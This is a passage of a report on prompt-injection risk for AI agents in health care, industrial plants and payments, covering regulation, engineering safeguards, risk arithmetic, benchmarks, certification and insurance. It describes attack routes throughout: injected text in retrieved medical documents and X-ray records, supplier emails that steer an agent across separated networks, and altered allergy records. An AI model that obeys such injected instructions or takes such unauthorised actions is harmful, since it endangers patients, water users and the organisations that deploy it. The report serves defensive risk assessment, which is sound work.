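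Newer studies use more realistic tests. *MPIB* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 9,697 medical cases with injections in the user's message or in retrieved documents. It measures the severity of harm separately from attack success, because an ordinary success rate can count a change of format the same as a dangerous dose. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tests groups of medical agents and counts only cases they answered correctly before the attack, which separates the attacker's effect from the system's own mistakes.

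*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes attacks on a medical workflow before and after its designers made it safer. The attacks used three routes, with 20 scenarios for each. One route was to alter information that the user's browser sent to the server. After the redesign, the server no longer put any of this information into the model's prompt, so those 20 attacks could not change the prompt. This is a better kind of fix than a filter, but the other two routes, including hidden text in X-ray records, could still be tested.

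### The edge of the medical-device rules

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat a patient is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to review it before sale. Since 2023, makers of new devices that can connect to the internet have had to show that the devices are designed securely and that vulnerabilities can be fixed later. An agent that chose insulin doses would fall under these rules. The rules do not require a test for prompt injection, but the FDA would examine the company's evidence that the agent is safe.

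Congress excluded several kinds of software from the device definition in 2016. They include software for administrative work, many functions of electronic patient records, and some software that supports clinical decisions. Decision support falls outside the definition only if

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline
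- it gives recommendations to a health professional
- the professional can independently review the basis for them

The last condition is meant to stop professionals from relying on the software blindly. In January 2026, the FDA also said it would not enforce device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

Independent review works well against faulty reasoning. If the software misreads a kidney test, a doctor who sees the test can correct the error. Review works less well if an attacker has changed the evidence, because the doctor then sees a false document that supports the recommendation. Giving the doctor a link to a trusted original, rather than a summary of the altered text, would help.

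The EU's medical device regulation covers more decision-support software. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a device, and in most cases an independent body must assess it. The manufacturer must also protect it against unauthorised access. But software that only stores records, arranges appointments or drafts letters is generally outside the regulation. The clinic's filing agent would therefore probably not need device review in either the US or the EU, even though deleting one allergy from a patient's record could be as dangerous as recommending the wrong drug.

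### What health-data rules add

The US Security Rule, issued under the health privacy law HIPAA, covers part of this gap. Health-care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle electronic patient data for them must analyse the risks to that data, restrict access, record activity and prevent improper changes or deletion. A hospital could violate the rule if it let its filing agent edit allergy records without restriction and had not considered how a letter might manipulate the agent.

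However, the rule lets each organisation choose reasonable measures, and it was written with people and conventional programs in mind. Its access checks will not stop a hijacked agent that has valid credentials. In January 2025, the US health department proposed stricter requirements, including an inventory of technology and a map of how patient data moves. These would help a hospital find its agents, but the proposal targets general cybersecurity, not prompt injection.

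The Security Rule also doesn't protect health data everywhere it goes. If a patient copies test results into a consumer chatbot, the rule usually doesn't bind the chatbot's provider, because the provider isn't acting for a hospital or an insurer. Lee and colleagues studied this kind of conversation, in which a patient asks for advice and no clinician is present. In the EU, the GDPR applies to both the hospital and the chatbot's provider and gives health data extra protection, but it addresses data security more directly than the safety of the advice.

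### Agents near physical equipment

Operators of power grids, water systems and factories use operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They already use older forms of machine learning to predict demand and detect worn parts, but they mostly use language models for tasks further from the equipment, such as searching manuals, planning maintenance and summarising alarms. If anything a language-model agent writes can reach the controls, an instruction injected into a supplier's maintenance note could, at worst, lead to an explosion, contaminated water or a power cut.

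In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in several other countries published principles for using AI with operational technology. They advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, decide whether a use justifies them, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The agencies say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They also recommend that plants send selected data out to an AI system instead of giving it a permanent connection into the plant.

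These principles are voluntary. The EU's NIS2 Directive is binding once a member state has put it into national law, which many did after the October 2024 deadline. It covers most medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, water, health care and other sectors. They must manage cyber risks, control access, check their suppliers and plan how to keep operating during an incident. Managers must approve these measures and can be held liable if they don't. Organisations must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

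NIS2 would apply to a hijacking that interrupted the water supply, but the directive does not mention agents or prompt injection, so operators have to work out for themselves that a text file from a supplier might be dangerous. The United States has no single equivalent for all these sectors, though the companies that run its main power grid must follow security standards.

### Why a relief valve does not read email

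Plant engineers assume that controls will sometimes fail, so they add protection that does not depend on those controls. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure reaches a set level, and a language model cannot instruct it to stay shut. An interlock prevents a dangerous combination, such as a heater running in an empty tank. If it has its own switch and wiring, it still works when the main control computer receives a malicious command.

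The size of the equipment can also set a limit. When a pump adds chlorine solution to drinking water, the dose in milligrams per litre is

r × C / F

where r is the pump's rate in litres per hour, C is the solution's strength in grams per litre, and F is the water flow in cubic metres per hour. Take a pump that cannot exceed 2 litres an hour, a solution of 120 grams per litre and a flow of 100 cubic metres per hour. The highest possible dose is 2.4 milligrams per litre, well below the World Health Organization's guideline value of 5. A hijacked agent could request a dose of 50, but the pump could not deliver it.

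The same pump becomes dangerous if the flow falls to 20 cubic metres per hour, because the maximum dose rises to 12 milligrams per litre. The plant therefore needs an interlock that slows or stops the pump when the flow drops. The agent cannot change the result if the interlock has its own flow sensor, but an attacker may defeat both protections if the interlock takes its reading from a database that the agent can edit.

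Separating a plant's control systems from its office network can stop harmful commands before they reach the equipment. A one-way gateway, for example, can send measurements to the office network while physically preventing commands from coming back. An agent on the office side can still give bad advice, but it cannot open a valve itself. If the digital controls become unreliable, staff can keep the service running by hand, provided enough of them still know how.

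### When the connection removes the protection

An agent weakens these protections when it can reach both sides of the separation. If an engineer gives it access to the office mailbox and the remote maintenance system so that it can carry out suppliers' requests, the agent connects two networks that the company had kept apart. An attacker who can persuade the agent by email to use the maintenance connection doesn't need to break through the gateway.

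An agent can also reach an industrial controller through people. It may draft new instructions for the controller, which an engineer reviews and installs during routine work. The physical gateway still blocks the agent itself, but the engineer carries its instructions past the gateway. The plant then depends on the engineer noticing a harmful change, and the experiments with hidden programming errors suggest that this is far from certain.

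Digital safety systems are vulnerable if they share a connection with the equipment they protect. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, so nobody was hurt. No AI agent was involved, but the attack shows the danger of letting one program or agent change both the process and its safety limits.

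The ability to run the plant manually can decay more slowly, as staff lose practice in the way Bainbridge described. The company can prevent this with regular exercises in which staff run the plant without the agent. Otherwise, its emergency plan may look complete but depend on skills that nobody has used recently.

### The sectors compared

The older safeguards tend to work against a hijacked agent if they restrict an effect directly, but often fail if they depend on judgement or truthful records. This difference is larger than the differences between sectors.

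| Older safeguard | Where it applies | Does it still work if an agent is hijacked? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic order limits | Brokerages | Yes, but bad trades below the limit still pass |
| Payee name check | Euro-area banks | Only if a person or ordinary software acts on the warning |
| Two approvals for a payment | Banks and other companies | Only if the second approver has independent information |
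| Fixed dose limits in an infusion pump | Hospitals | Yes, if the limits are suitable for the patient |
| Allergy check before a prescription | Hospitals | Not if the agent can alter the allergy record |
| Review by a clinician | Hospitals | Only if the clinician can check the original evidence |
| Relief valve or separate interlock | Industrial plants | Yes, within the dangers that engineers planned for |
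| Operation by hand | Industrial plants | Yes, if trained staff are available |

Infrastructure has the best safeguards against the most violent outcomes, because its engineers expected equipment and operators to fail. Its rules do less to keep services running. A safe shutdown at a water plant prevents an explosion, but an attacker who triggers one can still leave a town without water.

In finance, software can usually hold a suspicious payment, and most people can tolerate the delay. A trading firm can cancel its orders. Health care has no equally convenient way to stop safely, since withholding a drug can be as harmful as giving the wrong one. A hospital can cap the dose an infusion pump delivers, but no single cap is safe for every patient, and an emergency may require someone to exceed it.

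A hospital needs stronger prevention than a bank does for errors the bank can reverse. A bank can restore a customer's stolen money, often within a day, but compensation cannot restore the health of a patient injured by a manipulated prescription. Yet an agent that edits patients' allergy records may face no device review, while US brokers have had binding automatic limits on their orders for more than a decade.

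## How could an organisation show that a deployment is safe enough?

Neither the EU AI Act nor the American guidance for banks sets a limit on how often an agent may be hijacked, so an organisation has to set its own limit and show that its agent stays within it. A model's test score is not enough, because the loss from a hijacking also depends on what the agent can do and how soon someone stops it.

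*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), suggests what financial firms could record about their agents. The list includes the payments an agent can start, their maximum value and frequency, the outsiders it can contact, and the time needed to detect and reverse an error. AIUC, a startup that certifies agents, discloses that it profits when firms buy outside assurance, but any firm can collect these facts itself.

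Suppose a company wants an agent to read suppliers' invoices and pay them.

| What the company must show | Useful evidence | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms are possible | Every account, record and recipient within the agent's reach, with the worst use of each | A description of the agent's intended job |
| How likely a hijack is | Attacks on the finished agent by people or programs that revise them after each failure | The developer's score for the model |
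| What bounds the loss | Limits in the payment system that testers have tried to exceed | An instruction telling the model to stay under a limit |
| How soon someone would notice | The time staff took to find false payments in drills | A log that nobody reads |
| What would end the deployment | Thresholds chosen in advance and a named person who can withdraw the agent | A promise of regular reviews |

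The company should not take its list of harms from a ready-made test. When CAISI examined the AgentDojo test, it had to add attacks that ran an untrusted program, copied a user's files in bulk or sent personalised phishing emails. These attacks often worked, and a company relying on the original test would have learned nothing about them.

### Twelve malicious documents a year

Suppose that 12 of the documents the agent reads in a year contain an injection, and that each one succeeds with probability p. The formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one hijack in the year as

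1 − (1 − p)^12

The Gray Swan competition of March 2026 provides two possible values for p, 0.5% for its most resistant model and 8.5% for its least resistant. The yearly chance of a hijack is about 6% with the first value and 66% with the second. If a person independently checks each payment and stops half of the attacks that get past the agent, p is halved and the yearly chances fall to about 3% and 41%.

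Now suppose a successful attacker can empty an account holding €50,000. The €2,000 daily limit from the earlier example would cap the loss at €6,000 if the company discovers the fraud within three days. The average yearly loss is 12 × p × L, where L is the loss from one hijack.

| Success per document | Independent approval | Chance of a hijack in a year | Average yearly loss without a limit | Average yearly loss with the limit |
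|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 6% | €3,000 | €360 |
| 0.5% | Stops half | 3% | €1,500 | €180 |
| 8.5% | None | 66% | €51,000 | €6,120 |
| 8.5% | Stops half | 41% | €25,500 | €3,060 |

The limit cuts the loss by 88% but doesn't change the chance of a hijack. That reduction depends on detection, because an attacker who went unnoticed for 25 days could still take the full €50,000. Another drawback is that a person would have to release a genuine invoice for €4,180.

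All of these inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows how many malicious documents a typical company receives, and the competition's rates were not measured in real deployments. Its participants had advantages that a casual fraudster lacks, though an automated attacker might do much better than they did. The assumption that approval stops half of the attacks may also be optimistic. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate approval would lower the 66% only to 60%.

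The formula also assumes that the documents are independent. If all 12 are copies of one injection, they may all fail or all succeed. In that extreme case, the average loss stays the the same. At the higher rate, the chance of any hijack in a year would be only 8.5%, but a year with any hijacks would have 12 instead of one or two.

### The rule of three

A company that wants to show a low p might attack its agent many times and find that nothing works. The rule of three gives the conclusion it can draw. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

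p = 3/n

so 3,000 tests without a success support an upper bound of about 0.1% at 95% confidence. With 12 malicious documents a year, that would mean a yearly chance of at most about 1.2%. A single success among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

Small tests prove much less. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 50 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections, and ten of the models were never hijacked. The 95% intervals for those ten models' hijacking rates still reach 7%, slightly above the 6% from the rule of three because the paper uses a different method. At 7%, the company's agent would have a 58% chance of being hijacked within a year.

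The rule also requires tests that represent the attacks the agent will meet, and an adaptive attacker violates this condition. Suppose that 200 of a million possible wordings hijack the agent. A random sample of 3,000 wordings would miss all 200 about 55% of the time, and the company would correctly report an attack success rate below 0.1%. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it repeatedly, which raises the success rate to nearly 100%. CAISI's adaptive attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar effect.

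Testing with adaptive attackers is better, but the company should then count teams rather than attempts, because several thousand attempts by one team show mainly what that team can do. If ten independent teams each spend a week on the agent and all fail, the same reasoning puts the chance that the next comparable team succeeds at up to 26%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 teams to try and all fail. No company can arrange that many tests, so it can't prove by testing alone that a determined attacker will almost certainly fail.

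### When a result expires

Test results apply only to the agent that was tested. A new model may fail against injection wordings that the old one resisted, and a new tool may let an old injection do more harm. AIUC would also reopen the assessment after changes to the agent's instructions, data sources, memory, permissions or approval thresholds. Its list includes changes in the threat, so a result can become outdated even if the company has changed nothing.

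Repeating every test after each update would be expensive. AIUC considers targeted tests sufficient when the company can show that a change did not affect the other parts. This is easier to show for a change to a payment limit than for a change of language model, because a new model can respond differently to any document. Help Net Security reports that Sanmi Koyejo's laboratory at Stanford found that choosing attacks automatically reduced computing costs by 42% to 58% compared with simpler approaches.

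A company should also reassess whether its agent is safe enough after any hijack in deployment. The chance of two or more hijacks in a year would be about 0.2% if the 0.5% rate were correct, but 27% if the rate were 8.5%. A company that approved its agent based on the lower rate should therefore suspend it after the first hijack and treat a second as strong evidence that the estimate was wrong.

### Red-team reports and benchmarks

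A red-team report describes what particular attackers achieved against one version of an agent. To interpret it, a buyer needs to know how long the attackers worked, what they knew about the agent, whether they revised failed attacks and how many different techniques they tried. The buyer also needs to know whether the agent had the same tools and permissions in the test as it will have in deployment. Repairing the flaws that red-team tests reveal can prevent incidents, but a list of repaired flaws doesn't show how many remain.

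Benchmarks let a buyer compare models on the same cases. To test whether different benchmarks lead to the same choice, Li and colleagues ranked models on four of them and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. The result was 0.10, no better than chance. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the benchmarks test different behaviours and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Only two of them concern prompt injection. The others test whether an agent carries out a user's harmful requests and whether it breaks rules to reach a target.

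The two injection benchmarks also gave very different results. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were never hijacked on InjecAgent but were hijacked in 100% of AgentDojo cases. Li and colleagues attribute this to capable models following every instruction, including injected ones. The 100% figures are hard to reconcile with CAISI's results, in which the strongest existing AgentDojo attack succeeded only 11% of the time against a much older Claude model. An accidentally reversed score would produce this pattern, though nobody has confirmed such an error. If there was one, the benchmarks probably agree more than the published W suggests.

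Benchmarks have other weaknesses that do not depend on those figures. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that 34 used simplified test environments, 24 measured safety without usefulness, and only two weighted failures by severity. Without that weighting, an unnecessary notification can count as much as a $10,000 payment to the wrong account. None of the benchmarks checked whether an agent loses a safety instruction, such as "confirm before paying", when its runtime shortens a long conversation. Xiang and colleagues add that existing injection benchmarks use fixed attacks and can give a false sense of security.

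Most importantly for a deployer, Li and colleagues found that nobody had validated benchmark results against data on real incidents. A better score may well mean fewer hijacks in actual use, but how many fewer is unknown.

### Audits and certificates

An audit can examine an organisation's procedures or the agent itself. An audit for ISO/IEC 42001 certification examines the procedures. UL's *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) state that the service certifies a company's system for managing AI. It doesn't certify any separate product or application, and it isn't a safety certification.

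An auditor needs to examine the agents' logs, including the messages they sent one another, as well as their final output. Li and colleagues cite AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy in groups of agents, on which audits of the final output alone missed 41.7% of violations. AIUC advises treating a model's explanation of its own reasoning as unverified, because it may not describe the steps the model took.

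AIUC's own certificate, AIUC-1, covers agents more directly. The July 2026 version calls for adversarial tests at least every quarter, including tests in which outside experts check whether the agent makes unauthorised tool calls. Accredited auditors check the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The testing requirement sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary control, so a certified agent may still make payments without it.

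In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence that somebody tested agent-specific controls. But he notes that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. He therefore advises buyers to check that it applies to the version they will use and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

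Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies that were paid by the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that a lax certificate would cost them money, because their insurance business would suffer when a certified agent failed. That incentive is real, but AIUC collects its fees immediately and may not see losses for years.

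A buyer should also be careful with large test counts. According to AiNews, the voice company ElevenLabs said its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories under AIUC-1 before they could be insured. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. Even if no prompt injection had succeeded, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their success rate at about 0.7%, and only for attacks like those tested.

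AIUC says that certification guarantees nothing and that the firm using the agent remains responsible. It also warns that relying on a few assurance companies could create "correlated false confidence". If these companies all used the same tests, an attack those tests missed could work on every agent they had approved.

### Can insurance do the checking?

Unlike other providers of assurance, an insurer loses money if its assessment is wrong. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compares safer agents to cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes, whose owners pay lower premiums (Fortune, 2025). If a daily payment limit reduces the expected loss from €3,000 to €360, an insurer could offer a lower premium to companies that use one.

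However, the insurer has to know that the limit exists and works. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers usually cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed controls are real. Cyber insurance had the same problem. It took about 20 years to mature and, CSIS says, never developed a proper way to verify customers' controls.

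Many insurers have responded by excluding AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes standard wording, available since January 2026, for excluding generative AI from general liability insurance. Some exclusions are broader, such as one quoted in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) for claims involving "any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". A company could therefore have no cover for losses caused by its AI agent.

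A few specialist insurers cover AI, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool that it insures, which is closer to real assurance than a questionnaire. But insurers depend on most customers not having losses at the same time. Many agents run on the same few models, and attacks developed on one model often work on others, so a single successful prompt injection could produce thousands of claims at once.

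Proposals also differ on who should do the checking. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations that verify AI controls. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to developers choosing their own auditors and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. This would work only if insurers could examine the agents, so the two proposals may have to be adopted together.

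Supporters of audits and insurance mostly argue by analogy that these measures reduce incidents. Kvist cites cars, and Koyejo cites multi-factor login, which he says reduced breaches in a way that general policies could not. But Koyejo told Help Net Security that no large long-term study has yet compared incident rates for agents. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, which would help insurers set prices and let researchers check whether certified agents fail less often.

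### Four choices

The payments company can now decide. Suppose the agent would save it €10,000 a year in staff time, and the company could absorb a €6,000 fraud but not a €50,000 one.

The company could deploy the agent as planned, without a limit. At the 0.5% rate, the average loss of €3,000 is well below the saving. But one hijack could ruin the company, and it cannot show from its tests that the rate will stay at 0.5% against an attacker who adapts. Full deployment makes more sense for an agent whose worst action is easy to correct, such as one that sorts newsletters.

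Deploying with less access is the better choice. With the daily limit, the average loss stays below the saving even at 8.5%. If the company also finds the first false payment within three days and suspends the agent at once, the incident costs at most €6,000, however easily attackers can hijack the model. The decision then depends mainly on a limit and a detection time that the company can test itself, rather than on an attack success rate that nobody can predict. Restricting payments to accounts on the supplier list would reduce the risk further.

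For payments above the limit or to new accounts, the company can have an employee submit the payment. The agent prepares the order but has no access to the bank, and the employee checks the account against the supplier list before submitting it. The company saves less this way, and the employee can still make a mistake, but a hijacked agent cannot pay anyone on its own.

The calculation is different when the harm falls on someone else or money cannot repair it. A clinic cannot weigh a patient's life against the staff time its filing agent saves, and even a limit of one deleted allergy a day would be too high. A pharmacist could instead make every change to the allergy records after reading the original letter. If nobody has time to do that properly, the clinic should not use an agent for this task.

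Sometimes an organisation doesn't need an agent. If the printer and the other suppliers send their invoices in a fixed electronic format, an ordinary program can match them with purchase orders and pay the accounts on file. Somebody could still send a false invoice, but the program wouldn't treat any text in it as an instruction.
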